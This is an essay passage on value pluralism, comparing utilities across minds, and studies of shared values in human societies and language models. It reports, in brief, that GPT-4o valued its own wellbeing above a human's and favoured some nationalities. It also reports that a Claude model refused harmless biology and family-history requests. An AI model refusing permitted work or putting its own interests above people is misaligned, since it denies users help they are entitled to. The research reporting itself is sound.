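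Leibo and colleagues think that people generally can't tell which of their rules are needed for cooperation and which are merely silly, so they doubt that we could separate out the few essential ones even if we tried. A child, for example, is told off both for stealing and for putting her elbows on the table. If Leibo and colleagues are right, a short list like Hart's would be difficult to compile. But Hart gave a reason for each of his rules, and it is hard to think of a comparable reason for the rule about elbows.

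For AI, their approach means fitting each system to its setting rather than seeking one set of values for all. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps people write comedy but unacceptable from one that handles technical support. They recommend giving systems more information about their situation, letting communities shape the rules for the systems they use, updating those rules through continual feedback, and dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. They accept that some agents will seek power whatever we do, so they put more effort into preventing any one agent or coalition from dominating the others than into giving every agent the right motives.

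### Whether everyone must at least want peace

A critic may say that this arrangement has a common value after all, because courts and compromises appeal only to those who would rather not fight. Leibo and colleagues can reply, with Hobbes, that each party may want peace for its own reasons. Suppose a monastery and a wine merchant are neighbors. The monks want quiet so that they can pray, and the merchant, who does not care about prayer, wants the roads to stay open. Both want peace, but only as a means to these different ends. Peace is a common means, as electricity is, but they do not have to compete for it, because neither can be at peace with the other unless both are.

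This reply seems correct as far as it goes, and some conventions need even less. Someone who drives on the right in Britain is likely to crash, whatever he thinks of other drivers. But if he meets a red light on an empty road and nobody is watching, he will stop only from habit or because he thinks he should. A camera could catch him, but then the police have to send out the fines rather than take bribes, and somebody has to check on the police. In principle they could all watch one another, each honest only for fear of the rest, but this arrangement could collapse if enough of them decided together to stop. Real institutions probably depend on at least some people who value the rules for their own sake, though not everyone has to.

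Some people may have no reason to want peace. Hart assumed that people want to go on living, but Leibo and colleagues point out that many cultures put sacred values above survival. If a sect would rather die than share the river with wine drinkers, nothing the merchant offers will persuade it, and coercion is the only option left. Their example is the American federal government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. This did not impose a value in the strict sense, because a segregationist could obey the law and go on hating it. But the court took one side, which most readers will be glad of, rather than finding a rule that suited both.

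A patchwork society therefore needs somebody's values to determine which patches must give way. Leibo and colleagues partly concede this. They say pluralism often relies on widely held rules of procedure and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, though they regard these as products of history that people have to defend in practice, not as timeless truths. They also plainly prefer stability and divided power to conquest, a preference that a conqueror would not share.

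Peace that each party wants only for its own reasons is also as fragile as Rawls's modus vivendi. Bostrom writes that if the pi machine ever expected to get more digits by destroying the human species than by cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He also describes a possible solution: an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so, since they won't make deals with an agent they can't trust. If the sand-counter did the same, each machine would hold the value "that I keep my agreements". This has the same form as "that I survive", but each machine benefits from the other holding it.

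## Comparing how much things matter to different minds

If the sand-counter and the pi machine keep their agreements, they can divide the electricity without working out which of them cares about it more. They would have to if they had agreed to send each unit of electricity wherever it mattered most. People who agree about what matters can face the same difficulty. Ann and Ben both want suffering to end, but a nurse with one injection still has to know whose suffering it would reduce more. So far their pains have had numbers, 8 for Ann and 5 for Ben, as if somebody had measured both on one scale.

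The nurse must compare how much relief the injection would bring each patient if she wants to minimise total suffering, or how badly off each patient is now if she wants to put the worst-off first. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) says that most everyday comparisons are of gains rather than levels. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most, and doesn't need to know which friend is already happiest.

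### The same preferences on a different scale

Suppose A and B must choose together between two options, x and y. The table gives their utilities, the numbers economists use to represent how strongly an agent prefers one option to another.

| Option | A | B | Sum | B on a doubled scale | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first sum favours x and the second favours y, although B's preferences are the same in both. The numbers come from choices between gambles. If B is indifferent between a third option and an even chance of x or y, that option lies halfway between x and y, at 0.3 on the original scale and 0.6 on the doubled one. B would make the same choices on either scale, so we can't tell from those choices which scale is right.

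Temperature also has more than one scale, but we can put a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer in the same glass of water and see which readings go together. It is not clear what could play the part of the water for A and B. They may know everything about each other's choices, and agree that total satisfaction should be as high as possible, and still not know which option to pick. (The Nash bargain avoids this problem, but it takes into account what each could get by fighting.)

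### Robbins's challenge

Some economists used to argue for taxing the rich on the grounds that the more money a person has, the less an extra pound is worth to her. They concluded that a pound is worth less to a rich woman than to a poor man, so moving it from her to him increases total satisfaction. Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that the premise is about one person at different levels of wealth, whereas the conclusion compares two people.

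If two observers disagree about whether A prefers bread to cheese, they can ask A or watch what A buys. They can't settle in the same way whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because A and B may each claim to get more, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins wrote that testing their blood would measure blood, not satisfaction. If a member of a high caste insisted that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as a lower caste does, we could get angry with him but could not prove him wrong. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are "essentially normative". Trade does not depend on them, because a customer and a baker only need to know what each would rather have.

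Robbins had no objection to people making comparisons. He only wanted economists to admit that they had taken the assumption that people are equal from ethics. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 comment in which he called it "morally revolting", in most cases, for political calculations not to treat people as equal.

Still, some comparisons seem plainly true. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of a man who donates $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. He loses far less than the child can expect to gain. Harsanyi thought Robbins had exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons. We often misjudge other people's feelings, especially if their background is very different from ours, but that doesn't make our judgments meaningless.

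Doing without comparisons would also make it harder to combine agents' preferences. Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He wanted a rule that would follow unanimous preferences, let no single agent dictate the result, and rank any two options solely by how the agents rank those two. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts, Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this using rankings alone, and Amartya Sen later showed that this impossibility can be avoided once some comparisons between agents are available.

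### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to tell the group what to do. It assumes that each agent, and the group as a whole, rates a gamble at the average of its ratings of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that whenever all the agents are indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. For two agents, the group's ratings *W* must then follow this formula:

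*W* = *a* × (A's utility) + *b* × (B's utility) + a constant

The reasoning is roughly this:

1. If the agents' ratings of two gambles are the same, the group's must be too. So the group's rating depends only on the agents' ratings.
2. When a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each agent rates the toss halfway between its ratings of the outcomes. The group does the same with its own ratings.
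3. The group's formula must therefore turn the average of two sets of agents' ratings into the average of the group's two ratings. Only a weighted sum, with or without a constant, always does this. Multiplying fails, for example. If A and B rate one outcome at 2 and 0 and another at 0 and 2, both products are 0. They each rate a coin toss between the outcomes at 1, which gives a product of 1 instead of 0.

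According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but other economists have since proved the result in various ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the result holds approximately when groups nearly meet the conditions.

One can reasonably reject the second step. Suppose the single dose of the cure would do Ann and Ben equal good, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. The group must then also be indifferent between giving the dose to Ann and tossing a coin for it, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

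Even if we accept every step, the theorem doesn't determine *a* and *b*. If the group also prefers whatever some members prefer and none object to, both weights must be positive, as Karni and Weymark note. But with the original numbers, y wins whenever *b* is more than five thirds of *a*, so weights of 1 and 1 select x, while weights of 1 and 2 select y. Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because we can double B's scale, halve *b*, and get the same ratings for the group. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) observes that the theorem could not guarantee equal weights unless the agents' scales were already comparable. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that the weights are undetermined because several common units are equally valid and each gives different weights.

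The philosopher John Broome reads the theorem in the other direction, as Nebel explains in a forum comment. On this view, our judgment that relief for Ben counts for more than relief for Ann itself provides the comparison between their benefits. This makes sense for someone who thinks only the size of a benefit matters. But a nurse may treat Ann first because Ann is worse off, even if the nurse thinks Ann would benefit less. The nurse would not want us to infer from this choice that Ann's benefit was larger.

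### Imagining someone else's life

Harsanyi compared people by imagining being them. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Philosophers call this an extended preference. If everyone had the same extended preferences, those preferences would provide a single ranking of everyone's possible lives, and preferences between gambles over those lives would provide a common unit.

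Davidson found it unintelligible to ask what I would prefer if I were you. I could answer with what I now prefer or with what you now prefer, and there seems to be nothing else to say. Greaves and Lederman disagree. They think a man can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, just as a sick man can prefer being well, even if he can't bring about what he prefers.

The harder problem is that people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought the differences would disappear if we described each life fully, including the upbringing that produced the person's tastes. *Extended preferences* (Broome 1998) argues that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. For example, Olga values understanding and Neil values money. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes, and Neil would rather be the banker. Even if we add both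 upbringings to the descriptions, Olga's own upbringing will still make her prefer the academic's life.

Greaves and Lederman argue that the theory then has three options, all of them bad. First, it could count Olga's view. But she may think so little of bankers' tastes that, if she had to be Neil, she would rather be stuck in a university, and the theory could then no longer say that Neil's life goes better when he gets what he wants. Second, it could call one life better than another only when everyone agrees. But then one person who considered education a curse would make educated and uneducated lives incomparable. Third, it could require fully rational people to know which lives are better and to prefer them, which would make everyone agree. But this would be circular, because the theory was supposed to explain which lives are better by what rational people prefer.

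Their criticism applies to extended preferences as a foundation for comparisons. Imagining Neil's life may still be a good way for Olga to find out how he feels, particularly if she remembers wanting money herself.

### Equal ranges and physical measurements

We could also rescale each agent's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The philosopher Frederic Schick defended this as a just way of treating people alike. If x and y were the only options, A and B would then tie. The next table adds a third option, z, that nobody would choose. In the second row, B prefers x to z by as much as it prefers y to x, while A is indifferent between y and z. In the third row, A prefers y to z by as much as it prefers x to y, while B is indifferent between x and z.

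| Options | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 1 | – |
| x, y and a z that B hates | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x, y and a z that A hates | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

So the group can change how it ranks x and y because of an option it will never choose, which Arrow wanted to rule out. We could prevent this by using the best and worst outcomes each agent could ever face. But if the worst that could ever happen to one agent is an itch, that itch would count as much as another agent's torture.

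An equal range guards against a "utility monster", an imaginary being that benefits so much from resources that maximizing a simple sum of utilities would give it all of them. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses an AI system that would combine everyone's preferences into one. It recommends putting the preferences on a common scale and adding them, even for readers who worry about utility monsters, because any other method could lead the system to choose something bad for everybody. This argument supports using some weighted sum, but it doesn't favor any particular common scale.

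*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) claims to derive unique weights from the agents' preferences alone. But whatever feature of someone's preferences a method uses, we can ask why it should measure how much things matter to her. Davidson thought, as Robbins would have, that Schick's proposal is about how we ought to settle competing claims, not how strong anyone's desires are.

Someone who thinks experience is what matters can try to measure it. If the symmetry theory of valence were true, there would be an exact answer to whose pain was worse. An older idea is to count the smallest differences a person can notice. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness to help make comparisons. Davidson objects to a similar proposal because nobody has produced evidence that the smallest noticeable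 step is worth the same to everyone. If we counted these steps equally, a man who could distinguish forty degrees of comfort in armchairs would count for more than a man who could distinguish ten, even if neither cared much about armchairs.

Harsanyi argued that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, it would be bad science to suppose that one secretly feels more. Davidson replied with one of Harsanyi's own examples, a strong man who accepts lower wages than a weaker man because the work tires him less. We can predict the wage each man will accept without putting their utilities on a common scale, and doubling one man's scale would leave both predictions unchanged. So comparing their utilities would explain nothing about what either man does.

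This is a good reply if all we have to explain is people's choices. But if pain is a feeling, it may have effects besides choices, and we can look for them in the brain. Suppose activity in the same brain region rises and falls with the pain that Ann and Ben each report. Equal activity is then decent evidence of equal pain, because their brains are so similar. Comparing an elephant with a mouse would be much harder, because we would have to decide whether to measure the activity of the whole region or of the average cell, and neither animal could tell us which was right.

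### Davidson's answer

Davidson thought our own values already give us a standard of comparison. An interpreter relies on her values to find out what someone else wants, so she doesn't discover that person's desires first and then look for a scale on which to compare them. He wrote that this could be described as putting the other person in the interpreter's shoes, though he thought the metaphor misleading if taken seriously.

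This does explain why comparing people often seems easy. Suppose two men want to buy a woman's house, one to bring up his children there and the other to store his golf clubs. She will not think she needs a theory to tell whose desire is stronger.

But it is not clear that interpretation determines how strong desires are. The explorer at the river may learn that the woman she meets prefers water to berries and berries to fish, and how the woman would choose between gambles involving them. These preferences and choices fit both a woman who wants everything passionately and one who wants everything mildly. Davidson concedes that rescaling her desires would explain her behaviour just as well. He can say that the explorer should assume ordinary human strength unless something suggests otherwise, which is sensible advice when the other person is human. But he offers no method for hard cases, and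 he says that comparing two minds depends on a large degree of similarity between them.

### Fast minds, copies and unfamiliar feelings

Digital minds could differ from us in ways that make comparison harder. Suppose Cleo, a digital mind, thinks ten times as fast as Ben. Both get a toothache that feels equally bad from moment to moment, and both wait an hour for treatment. In that hour, Cleo experiences ten hours of pain. If pain matters because of how it feels, her wait should probably count ten times as much as Ben's. She might be able to check this by running at Ben's speed for a while and comparing the two experiences from memory. But if only preferences matter, speed may make no difference, since a mind that wants sand counted does not necessarily want it more because it thinks faster.

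An agent can change the result of a vote by copying itself. In the first table, the sum favoured x by 1 to 0.6. If B makes one copy of itself with the same preferences, y gets 0.6 twice and wins by 1.2 to 1, as it did when we doubled B's scale. Giving every agent the same range doesn't prevent this, because each copy gets a full range of its own. We could give all the copies one claim to share, but if one of them gets a toothache, the others' existence doesn't make its pain milder. Korsgaard denies that values add up across persons, so she doesn't have to let B win by copying itself. But then it is hard to see why a thousand copies in pain should have a stronger claim on our help than one.

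Unfamiliar feelings may be the hardest case. Harsanyi admitted that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of some very obscure abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves, even though they had human brains. An octopus might have feelings that no human has ever had. The sand-counter may have no feelings. If so, an uncounted grain doesn't matter at all when we measure feelings, but when we give every agent the same range, it could matter as much as Ann's agony, if each were the worst outcome for the agent concerned.

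Perhaps we should settle for rough comparisons. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a model in which some states of different minds are comparable and others are not. Suppose we know only that one of B's units is worth between 0.5 and 2 of A's. B's gain of 0.6 from y is then worth between 0.3 and 1.2 of A's units, so we can't say whether it outweighs A's loss of 1. But if B gained 3, this would be worth at least 1.5 of A's units, so y would be better. The $5 and the mosquito net are probably a case like this.

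### Rules that need few comparisons

A rule against attacking others requires very little comparison of this kind. If A and B both do better at peace than at war, they can see that the rule benefits each of them, however we scale their utilities. Ng makes a similar point about economics. Economists need no such comparisons to work out when an arrangement can't be changed to benefit one person without harming another, but they do need them for questions about equality and distribution.

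Even a rule against attacks has difficult exceptions. If Ann breaks Ben's window to escape from a fire, we excuse her because her life matters more to her than the window does to him. A very rough comparison is enough in that case. Dividing medicine, land or computing time requires more precise comparisons, because many of the claims will be close, and each new shortage requires new comparisons.

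Agents can avoid some of these comparisons by dividing goods they can measure. They might give everyone the same amount of water without asking how thirsty anyone is. Harsanyi notes that Rawls came to define the worst-off person as the one with the fewest "primary goods", rather than the one with the lowest utility. Dividing or comparing goods works fairly well for human beings, who need much the same things, but it would work badly for a frog and a camel, which need water to different degrees, or for Ben and a thousand Cleos.

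They could also adopt a convention, as Robbins did when he treated people as equally capable of satisfaction. But each agent would benefit from a different convention. Cleo would want to measure pain by the hours she experiences, and Ben by the clock. A short list of prohibitions would let them put off most of these arguments, so agents with very different minds are likely to agree on a lean system more easily than on a full one.

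## Evidence on whether separately formed agents hold the same values

Hart inferred the rules people would need from human weaknesses, but did not check whether actual societies had them. Anthropologists have described enough societies for other researchers to do so. Computer scientists have also begun to ask whether AI systems from different companies prefer the same things.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

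Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They took the problems from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They listed seven ways to cooperate: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Respecting superiors counts as cooperation because it can prevent fights. If two stags compare their strength and the weaker one walks away, neither gets hurt. The theory predicts that people in every society will consider all seven good.

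Curry and colleagues used an archive of anthropologists' reports, taking 60 societies that its compilers had selected to represent six regions of the world. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Only 761 did, but some covered several behaviours, so there were 962 judgements. All but one were favourable. The exception was a report that the Chuuk of the Pacific admire a man who steals openly, because it shows that he is not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk support respect for property.

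Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words such as "clan", "gallant" and "ownership" in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value. (The word count treats generosity as well as bravery as heroic, so that row does not compare like with like.)

| Value | Coded by hand, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
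|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Respect for property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The word count usually flags too many paragraphs. People had also coded 2,436 paragraphs by hand and found 138 about helping family. The word count flagged 110 of these, along with 469 others. Alfano and colleagues assume that it errs about as often in the other 196 societies, and infer that the true percentages there are close to those in the first column. That is reasonable, but a word count detects a subject better than an attitude, since a paragraph can mention a clan without praising anyone for helping it.

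The average society in the hand-coded study showed only 4.4 of the seven values, probably because anthropologists had not written about the others, not because the society rejected them. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more values. The figure for dividing resources was low partly because the coders counted sharing, which many societies praised, only if it settled or prevented a dispute.

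These results are strong evidence against the view that a society can regard almost anything as good or bad. They are weaker evidence that societies agree about what to do, because the categories are broad, a difficulty that Walzer's thin morality also faced. Reciprocity, for example, covers both revenge for an injury and forgiveness of someone who apologises, so a society that obliges a man to avenge his brother and one that expects him to accept the killer's apology would both count as valuing it. An earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite found that 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge, so societies differ a good deal on this. They also differ over who may own what, and in some of them people could own other people.

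The coders also counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Anthropologists tend to use such phrases for things people approve of, but counting them this way makes a nearly unanimous result less surprising.

Even where the approval is real, several of the seven values are relative to the person who holds them. A man who thinks it good to help his group usually means his own group. If people in two neighbouring valleys all value group loyalty, they will agree in the survey but may still kill each other over a pasture. Curry and colleagues list going to war for one's group as an example of this value.

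It is also unclear what would refute the theory. Curry and colleagues hold that people condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Alfano and colleagues similarly explain admired theft, such as Bedouin pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, as courage outweighing property. In a comment printed with the first study, the psychologist Paul Bloom was unsure what would refute the theory, and mentioned utilitarian friends who give family ties no special moral weight. The !Kung San of southern Africa are a possible counterexample, since one ethnographer reports that they attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. A defender could reply that they might still admire courage in someone who faces a lion.

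Bloom's friends also show that a description of a whole society can miss differences among its members. For example, an anthropologist may report that a people respects its chiefs without having asked everyone who has to obey them.

Human moralities may have more in common than the seven values. Bloom points out that people everywhere care about sex and about how others treat the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly argues that the theory neglects disgust. But societies that share strong feelings about corpses can still disagree about whether to burn or bury them.

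### The same values in a different order

Suppose a man learns that his brother has been stealing from the village grain store. People in one village would expect him to keep quiet, and people in another would expect him to tell the elders. The hand-coded study would give both villages the same score, because both value family and the group. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so two societies could approve of all seven and still disagree whenever two of them conflict.

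Curry and colleagues recorded only whether each value was present in a society, so they could not measure how societies rank the values. Their impression was that societies differ in whether they put family before the group and whether they put the duty of revenge before the wish for harmony. They also noted 18 cases in which the reports described two of the values as conflicting, half of them between family and group.

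People within one society can be torn in the same way. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of feuds in Montenegro in which everyone outside a feud badly wanted it to stop but also deeply respected a clan that refused to give up until it had evened the score.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has studied priorities more directly, by asking people to rate how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. Curry and colleagues cite his early results from students in 20 countries as evidence that people widely approve of loyalty to a group and respect for authority. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that nations also rank values in much the same order on average. In samples from 13 nations, benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. The order was similar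 among schoolteachers and students in more than 50 nations.

In a supplement to their study, Curry and colleagues summarise research in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia. People in all six countries largely agreed on how far others should tolerate various offences and how severely the state should punish them. This agreement is a good reason not to exaggerate how much priorities differ.

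However, two countries can have the same average rating for a value even when their people rate it very differently. If half of one country gives tradition a 6 and the other half gives it a 0, the average is 3, the same as in a country where everyone gives it a 3. People in the first country may still be in serious conflict over tradition. People's general ratings of values also don't reliably predict their particular choices. A father may sincerely rate benevolence above tradition and still refuse to attend his daughter's wedding because she is marrying outside the faith.

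### Whether language models come to prefer the same things

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which is impractical with most human subjects. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent.

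They then looked for numbers that would explain each model's choices. In their method, every outcome has an average utility μ, and its utility varies around that average with a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns a difference of zero into a chance of one half and a large positive difference into near certainty. If a model's choices were random or went round in circles, no set of utilities would fit them well. The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the groups of three that the researchers checked.

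More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different model families. This is weak evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because these models have much in common besides intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences became more alike because they had learned from overlapping text.

The measure of similarity also provides little information about hard cases. Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is at most 1. They multiplied the two models' utilities for each outcome, added up the products, and divided by a number that adjusts for the size of the utilities.

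| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A disease disappears | 10 | 10 |
| A city floods | −10 | −10 |
| A doctor tells a patient a painful truth | 1 | −1 |
| A doctor tells a patient a comforting lie | −1 | 1 |

The similarity is 198/202, or 0.98, although the models disagree on the only question in the table that decent people might disagree on. Two models can therefore appear almost identical because both disfavor floods.

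Some of the outcomes also begin with "you". If two models both want the outcome "You receive a pet parrot", each wants the parrot for itself, and they will score as agreeing even if only one of them can have it. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If another model did the same, their utilities would match more closely, even though each model would favor a different agent.

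Many readers will remember the study for a different result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If someone asked it directly, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. The ratio comes from fitting a curve to the model's choices:

*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, *b* is the utility of a single life from that country, and *a* is how strongly utility depends on the number of lives. As an invented example, suppose that *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States and that *a* is 0.2 for both. One Japanese life is then worth ten American lives, because 0.2 × ln 10 is about 0.46. If *a* were 1 instead, the same difference in *b* would give a ratio of only 1.6 to one. A ratio of ten may therefore mean that the model strongly favours one nationality, or that it has a mild preference and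 its utility depends little on the number of lives.

Forcing the model to choose also affects the result. A person who thought two lives equally valuable, but had to answer "A" or "B", might choose based on a slight association that she would never defend as a reason. Across thousands of questions, such associations could look like a consistent system of values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the way researchers ask questions can change the gap between models' stated preferences and those their choices reveal. Mazeika and colleagues did find some evidence that the utilities matter outside forced choices. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the model gives up nothing by naming one.

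### Conflicts between two good things

A better way to find disagreements is to look where values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in conversations with users. They took random pairs of these values and had language models write requests in which no response could fully satisfy both. In one request, a user who is about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. A model can hardly follow that instruction and also give sound business advice.

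Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. In more than 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000 the disagreement extended to most of the models. Anthropic's Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Google's Gemini models tended to prioritise emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. The models did not divide clearly by company on some other values, such as social equity.

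These numbers do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the requests to be divisive and made many of them harder by giving the user a strong opinion. Some differences between models also may not reflect different values. Claude 4 Opus refused far more requests about biology than other models did, largely because Anthropic had added a separate filter to block dangerous ones. The filter also stopped the model from helping with a harmless plan for studying synthetic biology.

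OpenAI's models often disagreed with one another, although the company had trained them all to follow the same published rules. Zhang and colleagues also gave these rules to three models and asked them to judge whether particular answers complied. Each pair of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a model had refused a user's request to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One judge model judged the refusal to be in the user's interest, while another judged that she was entitled to have her own family's story rewritten.

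*Mind the Gap* points out that when principles conflict, the people and programs that rank a model's answers during training have to decide which one to follow. Two companies could therefore adopt the same short list of values and still have models that act differently. If anything, a short list with no order of priority leaves the companies more to decide.

### Choosing the same thing for a different reason

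Two agents may also agree on every choice so far and still value different things. Suppose a woman always picks doctors who take time to explain her treatment, and by coincidence they are all family doctors. Her assistant might conclude that she values clear explanations, or that she likes family doctors. Both guesses fit her past choices, but they lead to different recommendations when she needs a surgeon.

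Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, turned this problem, which is their own example, into a test. It has two stages:

1. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The user always picks the option that combines, say, avoiding harm with formal language over the one that combines justice with informal language.
2. The model must then predict the user's choice between avoiding harm in informal language and justice in formal language.

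The model's prediction shows whether it has generalised from the value (the first option) or from the style (the second). The values came partly from Schwartz and partly from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties. Across nine models and more than 100,000 predictions, the models followed the value only 30% of the time. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and seeing more examples made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the figure to only 33%.

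The models may not have been making a mistake, since the user's past choices supported both explanations equally and formal language is easier to notice than a concern for avoiding harm. The researchers told the human volunteers which values were involved, so those checks do not show how often people would have worked out the value for themselves. The test also measures what models infer about a user rather than what they value themselves, so a thoroughly selfish agent could get a perfect score.

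Still, the result matters for anyone who measures common values by comparing choices. A person and a model may have chosen alike in every case so far even though the person cares about avoiding harm and the model follows something that tends to accompany it. They will disagree only when the two considerations favor different choices, perhaps in a situation nobody has tested.

The models also tended to give the same answers as each other. If each had followed the value in a random 30% of cases, two models would have agreed 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). They actually agreed 74% of the time on average, and slightly more often if they came from the same developer. Some of this extra agreement may come from some questions being easier than others. But it also suggests that the models had acquired similar habits of guessing, and such agreement would not be evidence that they had all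 found the right answer.

### Relatives and copies

Agreement between agents is evidence of convergence only to the extent that the agents reached their values separately. In the same way, if sixty people independently read a faded inscription and all report the same word, they are probably right, but if fifty-nine of them copied the first, there is only one reading.

No two human societies are separate in this sense. They belong to one species, inherited much the same emotions from earlier mammals, and have traded, intermarried, fought and spread their religions to one another for thousands of years. This contact makes it hard to treat societies as independent cases, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. The archive's compilers chose the 60 societies partly to reduce it, though Curry and colleagues acknowledge that it remains. Even a perfect choice of societies would remove only the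 effects of recent contact and leave those of common biology.

Some of the seven values may have a more general basis. Curry and colleagues note that deferring to a territory's current holder is widespread among animals. If distant species evolved this habit separately because it prevents constant fighting, then agents with no common ancestor might adopt it too. Such separate evolution would be better evidence than data from another sixty human societies. But an animal that retreats may just be avoiding a fight, without valuing the holder's claim.

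Language models are even less independent. They learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and companies train them by similar methods. Some are smaller versions of others. Agreement among models that stealing is wrong is mostly evidence that people often write this. Agreement between models and people is not independent evidence either, since the models learned from people. Developers also train models to hold certain values, so some of the values they share might count as imposed.

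Disagreement between such closely related agents is more informative. If models trained on much the same text still resolve conflicts differently, and brothers raised in one village take opposite sides in a feud, agents with less in common will probably disagree at least as much. This inference is uncertain because some disagreements are noise or, as with Anthropic's filter, unrelated to values. Companies may also want their products to seem different, which could exaggerate the disagreement.

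### A better test

A more convincing test would use agents that had formed without common data or ancestors. Researchers could train artificial agents from scratch in separate simulated worlds, with no human text and with different learning methods. They could also vary the facts Hart relied on, such as whether the agents can injure one another, how scarce food is, and how equal the agents are in strength. Hart's account predicts that something like property will appear where food is scarce and agents can harm each other. If it also appeared where neither was true, his explanation would be incomplete.

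The researchers should look at what the agents did when values conflicted, as well as which outcomes they liked. Suppose an agent has learned both to share food with its companions and to leave other agents' stores alone. The researchers could compare what it does when a companion is starving beside a stranger's store with what it does when a stranger is starving beside a companion's store. If it protects only the companion's store, its respect for property is really loyalty to its companions. The researchers could also borrow from Ashkinaze and colleagues and change whatever had always accompanied the rule in training, such as the colour of the stores.

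It would also matter whether the agents kept to a rule when they could safely break it. If they left another agent's property alone only while its owner could retaliate, they would have a truce rather than a common value. They might recognise that stealing is bad, as Critch expects successful civilisations to do, and still rob anyone too weak to fight back.

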